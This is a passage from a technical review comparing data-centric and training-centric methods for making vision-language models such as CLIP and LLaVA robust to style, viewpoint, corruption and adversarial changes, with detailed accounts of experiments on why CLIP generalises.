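# Data-centric and training-centric methods for the robustness of vision-language models

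## Vision-language models, input variation and the two routes to robustness

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes both images and text. Some VLMs match the two, such as by finding the caption that fits a photograph. Others write answers to questions about an image. Both types often fail when an input changes but the correct answer does not, for example when a chair is photographed from below, an image is blurred, a question is reworded, or an attacker alters pixels by amounts too small to notice. Robustness is the degree to which a model remains accurate under such changes.

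Researchers have pursued robustness along two routes. One is to build more varied or more difficult examples for training and testing. The other is to change how the model learns from the same examples, by modifying the loss (the number that training minimises), the optimisation procedure or the architecture. It remains unclear which route protects a model against more kinds of change, and with what drawbacks.

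### CLIP: matching images with captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP's image encoder turns an image into a vector, and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The image encoder is usually a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. In a name such as ViT-L/14, L means "large" and 14 is the patch width in pixels.

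Training makes the vectors of matching images and captions similar. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, and let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $v_i$ the vector of its caption, both scaled to length one. The dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is then the cosine of the angle between image $i$ and caption $j$. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_k/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(u_k\cdot v_i/\tau)}\right]$$

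The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all $N$ captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$. Both rise when matching vectors move together and mismatched ones move apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

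The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. CLIP adjusts it during training, starting from 0.07 and going no lower than 0.01. If the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 with the image and a wrong one has 0.20, the model gives the right caption about 4 times the probability of the wrong one at $\tau = 0.07$, and about 22,000 times at $\tau = 0.01$. A small difference in cosine can therefore produce high confidence, and a change to the image that turns its vector slightly may be enough to remove that difference.

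A trained CLIP model can classify images without any labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The model predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's vector. Poor wording in these sentences can therefore cause errors, even though the task is image classification. Radford and colleagues point out that "boxer" on its own could mean a breed of dog or an athlete, and that adding "a type of pet" resolves the ambiguity.

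### Models that answer in words

A matching model can only rank texts that somebody supplies. To get free answers, developers attach an image encoder to a large language model, the kind of network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the model LLaVA this way, from CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, a language model called Vicuna, and a matrix $W$ between them. The encoder turns the image $X$ into a grid of vectors $Z$. Multiplying by the matrix gives $H = WZ$, a sequence of vectors with the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes $H$ alongside the words of the question $q$, and the probability of an answer $a$ with $L$ tokens is

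$$p(a \mid X, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(a_i \mid X, q, a_{<i})$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens already written and $\theta$ for the trainable weights. Training raises the probability of the reference answers. In the opening stage only $W$ changes, on image-caption pairs. In the next stage $W$ and the language model change together, on conversations and questions about images. The CLIP encoder stays frozen (its weights do not move) throughout.

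Newer models keep the three parts and train more of them. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder starts from SigLIP-2 (a relative of CLIP), a small network merges each 2 × 2 block of image vectors into one, and the language model is Qwen3. Training first updates only the merging network, then all three parts. The encoder of the previous model, Qwen2.5-VL, was first trained on a CLIP-style objective, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Qwen3.5 learns from mixed sequences of text, images and video, but its vision encoder still turns the images into tokens for the language model, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes.

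This structure limits where a repair can work. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. If blur makes the encoder turn two different images into nearly the same vectors, even a better language model will not be able to tell them apart. In a model like LLaVA, the question never passes through the image encoder, so retraining only the encoder does not directly address errors caused by the question's wording.

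### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Few groups can afford to train such models from scratch, so most robustness work fine-tunes a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and can damage the model's existing abilities.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common cheaper version. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and train an addition to it:

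$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, while its LoRA addition with $r = 8$ has 16,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ permanently, so the fine-tuned model runs as fast as the original.

### Kinds of input variation

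An input variation is a change to the image or the text that should leave the correct answer the same. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, distinguish natural shifts, which involve only unmodified images, from synthetic ones, which researchers make by editing images in order to test robustness. Research on VLMs deals mostly with these six kinds:

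- Scene and style: a pencil sketch of a banana where the training images were photographs. This is a natural distribution shift, a difference between training and test images that arises in the world.
- Viewpoint: the same bicycle from the side and from directly above. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Omniview-Tuning*, call a CLIP-type model invariant to viewpoint if the image vectors of any two views of an object lie within a small distance of each other.
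- Corruption: a fixed alteration such as blur, noise, fog or resampling, made without reference to any model. The benchmark of Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), *VLM-RobustBench*, has 42 corruptions at three strengths each, plus seven on-off changes such as turning the image upside down.
- Adversarial perturbation: a pattern computed to make a given model fail, with a cap $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon = 4/255$ allows each value to move by at most four steps.
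- Rewording: "How many dogs are there?" becomes "Count the dogs in the picture."
- Questions chosen because models fail them: an annotator writes questions about a photograph and keeps those that a strong model answers wrongly.

The last kind fits the definition poorly. Its inputs are unaltered, so a failed question has no easier version with the same answer from which to measure a drop in performance. The result also depends on which model's failures were used to select the inputs. ImageNet-A, which Taori and colleagues include among their tests, consists of photographs that one particular classifier got wrong, so that classifier scores badly on it by construction, though other classifiers may do better. Some papers, such as *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), call naturally occurring hard inputs "natural adversarial", although no one has computed a perturbation for them.

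The list is incomplete. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), for example, studies distractors in the image that have their own meaning and interfere with the model's reasoning more than with its perception.

### What each route holds fixed

Nearly all the training in question has the form

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

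where $D$ is the set of examples, $f_\theta$ the model with its weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. (In CLIP's case the loss compares the examples of a batch with one another, but the division of roles is the same.) A data-centric method changes $D$ and nothing else. A training-centric method keeps $D$ and changes $\ell$, the architecture $f$ or the way the minimisation proceeds.

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is one of the cleanest data-centric experiments. It fixes the training code, the CLIP architecture and the compute, invites participants to submit training sets, and evaluates every resulting model on the same 38 tests. *DiffCLIP* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2025), by contrast, keeps the image-caption pairs and changes only the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that weigh the pieces of an input against each other. Its layers compute two sets of attention weights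 and subtract one from the other to cancel attention to irrelevant regions. Hammoud and Ghanem divide work on CLIP into training-centric, model-centric and data-centric. This report groups the first two together because a new loss and a new architecture both leave the examples unchanged.

The distinction between data-centric and training-centric methods is less clear when a method creates examples during training. Random augmentation, such as cropping each image at a random place, counts as data-centric even though it produces images that were not in any dataset, because the loss stays the same, the alterations don't depend on the model, and all the crops could in principle be stored beforehand. Mixing distorted images into reinforcement learning also counts as data-centric if the reward stays the same.

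Adversarial training counts as training-centric, although it also produces new images and its users often describe it as a kind of augmentation. It changes the optimisation by perturbing each image against the model's current weights, so the examples are created during training and go out of date as the weights change. By the same reasoning, a stored set of images attacked using an older model is data, and so is a stored set of questions that an older model failed. One could instead classify methods by whether they need new images, but classifying them by their dependence on the current weights has the advantage of reflecting how much computation must be repeated. Adversarial training has to compute its perturbations again in every run, whereas a stored dataset only has to be created once.

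Many methods change both the data and the training. Ruan and colleagues describe two obstacles to viewpoint robustness, a scarcity of captioned multi-view images and unsuitable fine-tuning methods, and they address each. For the data, they assemble 4.6 million image-text pairs showing objects from many sides. For the training, they add a consistency loss, a term that penalises different outputs for two versions of the same input, here different vectors for two views of one object. They apply this term only to the views whose vectors currently lie furthest from the object's typical vector. This selection is part of the training method because it depends on the model's current weights and adds no images to the dataset.

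### Coverage, efficiency and fair comparison

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Write $\text{Acc}_k$ for its accuracy on the same inputs after variation $k$. The coverage of a model, at a margin of $m$ percentage points, is the set of variations that cost it no more than that:

$$C_m = \{\,k : \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_k \le m\,\}$$

Saxena and colleagues publish two measures of this kind. Benign@Low is the fraction of their 42 corruptions, at low strength, that lower accuracy by at most one point. Their Severe-Failure Rate is the fraction of all 133 settings in which the model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. Any such fraction depends on which corruptions are included. Ten of the 42 alter colour or tone and five alter geometry, so a model that tolerates colour changes scores higher than one that tolerates rotation. Coverage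 will also look better than it is if the model can answer the test questions without the image, because corrupting the image will then do little harm. Saxena and colleagues check for this by measuring how much accuracy falls when they remove the image.

For adversarial perturbations, robust accuracy replaces $\text{Acc}_k$. It is the share of $n$ inputs that stay correct under every permitted perturbation $\delta$:

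$$\text{Acc}_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

where $|\delta| \le \varepsilon$ applies to every pixel. Nobody can try every $\delta$, so in practice researchers run a particular attack and report how many inputs survive it. A stronger attack may bring the number down. A robust accuracy means little unless the attack and its $\varepsilon$ come with it.

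Efficiency is the robustness gained per unit of compute, data and human labour, with any loss of clean accuracy counted against it. Clean accuracy has to count because a model that gives the same answer to every input has perfect coverage but is useless. Compute, data and labour have no common unit. For example, a consistency loss may add GPU hours but no labour, while a set of hand-written questions may do the opposite. One method is therefore clearly more efficient than another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Otherwise, the choice depends on which resources the user is short of.

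A fair comparison of two methods requires the same base model, the same data budget and the same test. The base model matters because clean accuracy and accuracy under variation tend to rise together. Taori and colleagues describe one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted test and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted test but loses more accuracy, 14 points compared with 5. They propose measuring effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on the shifted test exceeds that of ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. A method can raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies, so they also propose measuring relative robustness, which is the gain in accuracy on the shifted test over the same model without the method.

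Even that correction can mislead when the models had different training data, because the result depends on which test is used to measure clean accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of test can reverse the conclusion about robustness. A model looks unusually robust when the reference test comes from another model's training source, because its score there is low for reasons unrelated to robustness. They propose controlling for accuracy on several reference tests at once, one for each training source.

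Matching the number of examples in each dataset is not enough to equalize the data budget. Gadre and colleagues fix the number of samples processed in training, including repeats, so with a budget of 12.8 billion, a dataset of 6.4 billion pairs gets two passes and one of 3.2 billion gets four. Comparisons between data-centric and training-centric methods must also account for compute, because a training-centric method may use several times more of it on each sample. For a controlled comparison of models, Yang and colleagues use the same training recipe to combine each of 70 image encoders with each of three language models.

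The most informative way to separate the effects of the data and the loss is to fine-tune one base model four times: on the old data with the old loss, on the new data with the old loss, on the old data with the new loss, and on the new data with the new loss. Either all four runs or none should use LoRA, since LoRA itself restricts the optimisation. If a study reports only the base model and the combination, readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from the new images and how much from the new loss.

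## Changes of scene and style: the experiments on why CLIP is robust

Earlier image classifiers lost much of their accuracy on sketches, paintings and objects in unusual settings. The CLIP models that OpenAI released in 2021 lost considerably less. CLIP differed from those classifiers in its training images, its use of captions and its loss function, any of which could have been the reason. Researchers have since trained many smaller CLIP models, changing one factor at a time, to find out which it was.

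### Effective robustness

Most of these experiments take ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, as the reference. They then test the same classes on images of a different kind:

- ImageNetV2: new photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's collection process.
- ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-R: paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 of the classes.
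- ObjectNet: objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.
- ImageNet-A: the photographs, mentioned earlier, that one particular classifier got wrong.

To calculate effective robustness, researchers fit a curve $\beta$ to ordinary ImageNet-trained models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

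$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. At 75% ImageNet accuracy, an ordinary model would therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2 and a CLIP model about 69%. This gap of about 6 points is CLIP's effective robustness.

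A change can raise effective robustness just by making a model worse, because a model that guesses at random scores 0.1% on both tests and so loses no accuracy between them. The measure also depends on the reference test. When Shi and colleagues controlled for accuracy on several reference sets instead of ImageNet alone, the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank, so some of CLIP's apparent robustness may come from the choice of reference.

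### Five candidate causes

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution (the kinds of images in it), the training captions, the written prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. Taori and colleagues had already ruled out size by finding that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy on both tests but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

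To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural text. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they used ImageNet's published image addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, and the text contains the class name for 94% of them. They trained a CLIP model on the images and text, and an ordinary classifier with the same type of image encoder on the images and class labels.

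The classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet and the CLIP model only 31.5%, too large a gap for a direct comparison. But Fang and colleagues also trained classifiers on smaller shares of the images, and two of these come close to the CLIP model's accuracy:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
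| CLIP, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

Interpolating between the two classifiers predicts that a classifier at 31.5% would score about 25% on ImageNetV2, 12% on ImageNet-R, 4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 7% on ObjectNet. The CLIP model does slightly worse on three of the sets and about two points better on ObjectNet. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of model were also trained with different optimisers and numbers of passes through the data. Still, these differences could hide a benefit from captions only if they cancelled it almost exactly.

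Half a million captions may be too few for a model to learn much from language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million pairs, and a new image encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose to 35.6%, and to 38.3% with the text encoder frozen, but effective robustness did not improve.

Fang and colleagues then used YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, because CLIP models trained on it do show effective robustness. They started from an image encoder trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive loss that pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of the same image. They searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images that matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the encoder on those as an ordinary classifier. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted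 sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two have similar effective robustness, although the classifier's training used the captions only to search for class names.

SimCLR is itself contrastive, so this comparison does not test the contrastive loss. To test that loss, Fang and colleagues evaluated models that other groups had trained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which they class as contrastive methods. These models showed little or no effective robustness. Prompts did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred trials with different templates, class names and even random words, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and by no more than mixing in random guesses would raise it.

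That leaves the training distribution. Models trained on YFCC had more effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet, with or without captions.

### Does data work beat training work?

Fang and colleagues' results support the claim that training images explain most of the difference in robustness between CLIP and ordinary ImageNet models. They do not establish the broader claim that better data is a more promising route to robustness than better training.

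How much a factor seems to matter depends on how far the experimenters vary it. Fang and colleagues varied the images a lot, from ImageNet's curated photographs to the images people upload to Flickr, but they used only standard training methods, none of which was designed to make a model ignore style. They did not try, for example, adversarial training, a different attention mechanism, or a consistency loss between a photograph and a sketch of the same object.

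One exception in Fang and colleagues' results is the masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. When trained on the same ImageNet images, it had higher effective robustness than the contrastive methods. It was still much less robust than CLIP, and they leave the cause open. But the result shows that changing how a model is trained can have some effect on robustness without any new images.

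The models were also small. The ImageNet-Captions experiments used a ResNet-50 (a mid-sized convolutional network) and fewer than half a million images, and even the YFCC models stayed below 40% accuracy on ImageNet. These experiments would not have detected an effect of language that appears only at high accuracy or with hundreds of millions of captions.

Finally, a training-centric invention made the data-centric gain easier to achieve here, because CLIP's loss accepts captions as they are. A classifier needs a label for every image, and the word search on YFCC-15M discarded the 89% of images it could not label. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that language helps indirectly in this way, by making a diverse training set much easier to assemble.

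Other work gives the stronger conclusion some support. Taori and colleagues tested models on shifts like ImageNetV2, and among those above 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the main ones to stand out had trained on substantially more data than ImageNet contains. But not every model trained on more data stood out, so the kind of data seems to matter.

### Which images help

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared six sources of image-text pairs: Flickr (YFCC), Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two general web collections, LAION and Conceptual Captions. They trained CLIP models on 5 to 15 million pairs from each. No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. The sources were nearly indistinguishable on ImageNetV2.

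CLIP models trained on a mixture of 7.5 million YFCC pairs and 7.5 million LAION pairs had effective robustness between that of models trained on either source alone. Training on all 30 million pairs gave the same intermediate result, so the smaller amount of data from each source was not the cause. On each shift, the mixture beat the weaker source but never matched the stronger one. This complicates the idea that diversity by itself makes CLIP robust.

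Nguyen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple mathematical model. Suppose there are two classes, and that an example of class $y = \pm 1$ is $x = yw$ plus noise, where the direction $w$ describes how the classes differ in the training data. In the reference test the classes differ along $w_1$, and in the shifted test along $w_2$. The signal-to-noise ratios of the two tests are $s_1$ and $s_2$. With enough data and dimensions, the accuracy on test $j$ approaches

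$$\text{acc}_j = \Phi\big(c\, s_j \cos(w_j, w)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\cos(w_j, w)$ measures how well the training data match the test, and $c$ combines the amount of data, its noisiness and the quality of the training algorithm. Since $c$ is the same for both tests, it cancels out of the ratio:

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)} = \frac{s_2\cos(w_2, w)}{s_1\cos(w_1, w)}$$

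More data of the same kind or a better algorithm raises both accuracies but does not change this ratio. The ratio changes only if $w$ changes, which requires different data. Mixing two datasets gives a $w$ whose direction lies between theirs, so the ratio also falls between theirs.

The theoretical model assumes that training methods can't improve effective robustness, so it doesn't prove that they can't. In it, every algorithm finds $w$ plus some random error, and algorithms differ only in the size of that error. This excludes a loss that systematically steers training away from $w$, for example by penalising any reliance on texture. The model explains why ordinary changes of training make little difference, but it doesn't show what a more targeted change could do.

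### Has CLIP already seen the test images?

Neither experiment identifies what web images provide that ImageNet lacks. One possible answer, which would make CLIP's robustness less impressive, is that they include the test images or close copies of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M, a public dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was more accurate on sketches with close matches in its training data, reaching up to 69% on duplicated sketches and 35% on those with no similar counterpart.

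To see how much this mattered, they removed the close matches and trained CLIP again. They measured similarity as the cosine between image vectors from an existing CLIP model. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that, so the remaining web data was no closer to the test than ImageNet was. This removed 8.3 million of the 201 million images they started with (LAION without duplicates, plus ImageNet).

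Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%, so roughly 30 points of effective robustness remained. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches contribute to CLIP's robustness but cannot be the main explanation for it.

They acknowledged a gap in their method. For a test sketch of a dog, it deleted closely similar sketches, such as those of other dogs, but left sketches of different objects, so CLIP could still have learned what sketches look like in general. A year later, several of the same researchers removed the style altogether. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set strict confidence thresholds,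 so about 98% of the selected images belonged to the intended type. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. At least 6.4% of the dataset left after the 2023 deletions turned out to be renditions.

They then trained CLIP models on datasets of 57 million pairs each and tested them on cleaned versions of the usual test sets, from which they had removed images of the wrong type:

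| Training set | Average on natural test sets | Average on rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half, although the model did slightly better on photographs. On most rendition tests, the natural-only model's accuracy stayed near 0.4 times that of the random-LAION model as the datasets grew from 4 million to 57 million pairs, so more photographs alone show no sign of closing the gap. On the photographic shifts (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), the natural-only model kept the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data.

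The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog without having been trained on sketches of dogs, but it does much better if its training data included sketches of something. Whether the model generalised or was trained on sketches hardly matters to a developer who only wants it to handle sketches, but it matters a great deal for styles that nobody has collected. The data-centric approach widened CLIP's coverage of renditions mainly by including renditions in the training set, which helps much less with styles missing from that set.

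### How far CLIP generalises to a new style

Some generalisation remains. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured it by controlling which styles and classes appeared together. They trained CLIP on mostly natural images and added clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles in different combinations, keeping the total size comparable. For sketches, every model faced the same test classes, and only the model in the last row below had seen sketches of those classes in training:

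| Images added to the natural ones | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| All other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| All other styles, and sketches of other classes in the test's list of possible answers | 28.1 |
| All other styles, and sketches of classes outside that list | 36.9 |
| All other styles, and sketches including the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on other styles improved performance on sketches by about 11 points, so diversity helps even when the test style is absent from the training data. The improvement closed less than half of the gap to a model whose training data included sketches of the tested classes.

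Adding sketches of some classes made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched. When they instead added sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test, the shortcut did no harm and accuracy rose to 36.9%. A data-centric fix that covers only some of the relevant classes can therefore lower accuracy on the others.

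Models failed more clearly on doodles. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% from the others. Removing the style from the captions, so that "a quickdraw of a dog" became "an image of a dog", moved the vectors of doodles closer to those of other images but did not improve accuracy. The image encoder still processed doodles differently in its intermediate layers, using fewer of the features it used for other styles. Kempf and colleagues argue that sharing these features is what lets a model transfer what it learns about a class from one style to another. If so, adding varied images helps only when training leads the model to process them similarly, which training-centric methods might be able to encourage.

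### Whether captions matter after all

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. The classifiers became more robust as the styles became more varied, but CLIP was consistently ahead. This conflicts with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions make no difference once the images are the same.

Caption content may explain the disagreement. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) analyses a mathematical model in which each caption always names the class and mentions each other feature with probability $\pi$. When $\pi = 0$, the caption is just a label, and training on it gives no more robustness than ordinary classification. Captions that describe more features help the model separate the object from things that often appear with it, such as cows from grass. In Kempf and colleagues' data, about half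 of the captions for non-photographic images named the style, as in "a sketch of a dog", which a class label does not do. ImageNet-Captions consists almost entirely of photographs, so models had less opportunity to learn that distinction from its text. This explanation is plausible, but Kempf and colleagues did not test it by stripping the captions and repeating the comparison with classifiers. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reports related evidence that models trained on captions transfer better than SimCLR models when the dataset is large enough and its captions are descriptive and consistent.

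A later experiment supports Fang and colleagues, but only on easier tests. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, a method that learns from images alone, on the same 10 million web images with the same architecture. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each model's image vectors. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%, so both lost about 13 points. But ImageNetV2 and their only other robustness test, CIFAR-10.1, both consist of new photographs much like those in the original datasets. They also found that CLIP tends to group images by the object they show, even across styles, while DINO responds more to colour and style. Any advantage from captions would be most likely to appear on sketches and paintings, which they did not test.

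### Changing the training and keeping the images

A more direct test of the training-centric route is to change the training method while keeping the same images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) did this with small image classifiers. It added a loss term that makes the similarities between image vectors match the similarities between written descriptions of the images' classes, so that, for instance, two breeds of dog end up closer together than a dog and a truck. Accuracy rose from 10.6% to 15.0% on ImageNet-R, but it also rose from 58.7% to 65.6% on the unaltered test images, so the gain on ImageNet-R may reflect a better classifier in general. Without a fitted curve $\beta$ for comparable models, it is unclear whether effective robustness rose or fell.

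*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) proposes CLIP-DCA, an objective for fine-tuning an existing CLIP model. It encourages the encoders to represent an image's style but discourages the final classification from depending on it. As the test images became less like the training data, accuracy fell less steeply with CLIP-DCA than with ordinary fine-tuning. An older method that trains the model not to represent style at all did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods are meant to make the model robust to style, so the outcome depends heavily on how the loss is designed to do this.

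DiffCLIP, Hammoud and Ghanem's change to CLIP's architecture, offers the most controlled comparison. An ordinary attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each image patch or word. It compares one patch's query with every patch's key to get weights that add up to one, then uses those weights to average the values. Irrelevant patches still get some weight, which Hammoud and Ghanem call attention noise.

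Differential attention splits the queries and keys into halves, $Q_1, Q_2$ and $K_1, K_2$, and computes two sets of weights:

$$A_1 = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt{d/2}}\right),\qquad A_2 = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt{d/2}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the full query vector, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output subtracts one set from the other:

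$$\text{DiffAttn}(X) = (A_1 - \lambda A_2)V$$

where $V$ holds the values and training adjusts $\lambda$, starting near 0.8. Suppose an image has two patches, a dog and a lawn. If $A_1$ gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and $A_2$ gives both 0.5, then at $\lambda = 0.8$ the result is 0.2 for the dog and zero for the lawn. The layer has removed the weight that both maps gave to the background. In principle this should help when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar scene, although nothing in the method specifically targets style.

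Hammoud and Ghanem trained CLIP and DiffCLIP on two datasets, CC3M (2.3 million pairs after downloading) and CC12M (7.9 million). This produces the four-way comparison of data and method described in the previous section, though for training from scratch. The zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Model | CC3M | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 13.6 | 31.8 |
| DiffCLIP | 14.4 | 33.8 |

Moving to the larger dataset added 18 to 19 points, while changing the attention added 0.8 to 2.0 points. The comparison somewhat favours data because every model made 40 passes through its dataset, so the CC12M models processed more than three times as many examples. The new attention layers add only about 0.003% to the number of parameters.

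On the shifted versions of ImageNet, DiffCLIP trained on CC12M beat CLIP by 2.1 points on average. Using differential attention only in the image encoder gave gains of 2.3 points on the shifted sets and 1.9 on ImageNet, so most of the benefit seems to come from the image encoder. Another variant, which started $\lambda$ at a different value in each layer, gained 2.8 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 on the shifted sets.

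Hammoud and Ghanem do not calculate effective robustness, but DiffCLIP's gain in it must be smaller than 2.1 points, because the model's higher ImageNet accuracy would predict some improvement on the shifted sets anyway. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and slightly lowered accuracy on photographs. The two averages cover different test sets, and only the replacement targeted a particular style. Even so, the evidence strongly favours data-centric methods for changes of style that a developer can anticipate and collect examples of.

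## Changes of viewpoint: multi-view data with and without a new loss

The web contains many sketches and paintings, so CLIP's training data covered many styles without anyone planning it. Unusual viewpoints are scarcer. People seldom photograph a sofa from directly above, for example, and cropping or rotating a flat picture cannot show a side that the camera missed. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion web pairs, scores 86.8% on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes but only 53.2% on ImageNet-V+. That dataset contains 100,000 renderings of 3D objects from 100 ImageNet classes, at viewpoints that a search algorithm picked to fool a classifier. The viewpoints probably account for much of the gap, though some of it may come from the artificial look of the renderings.

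Omniview-Tuning (Ruan et al., 2024) combines multi-view data with a new loss. Its ablation adds the method's parts one at a time, on the same dataset, to measure how much each contributes.

### Building the multi-view dataset

The dataset, MVCap (Multi-View Caption), has two halves of similar size. For the synthetic half, Ruan and colleagues took 3D models from public collections and discarded those that were noisy or hard to identify. They used OpenShape, which turns 3D shapes into vectors comparable with those of category names, and kept the objects whose vectors matched a category well. This left 24,495 objects in more than 1,600 categories. They rendered each object from 100 random viewpoints, for about 2.4 million images. All the viewpoints lie in the upper hemisphere, so no image shows an object from below.

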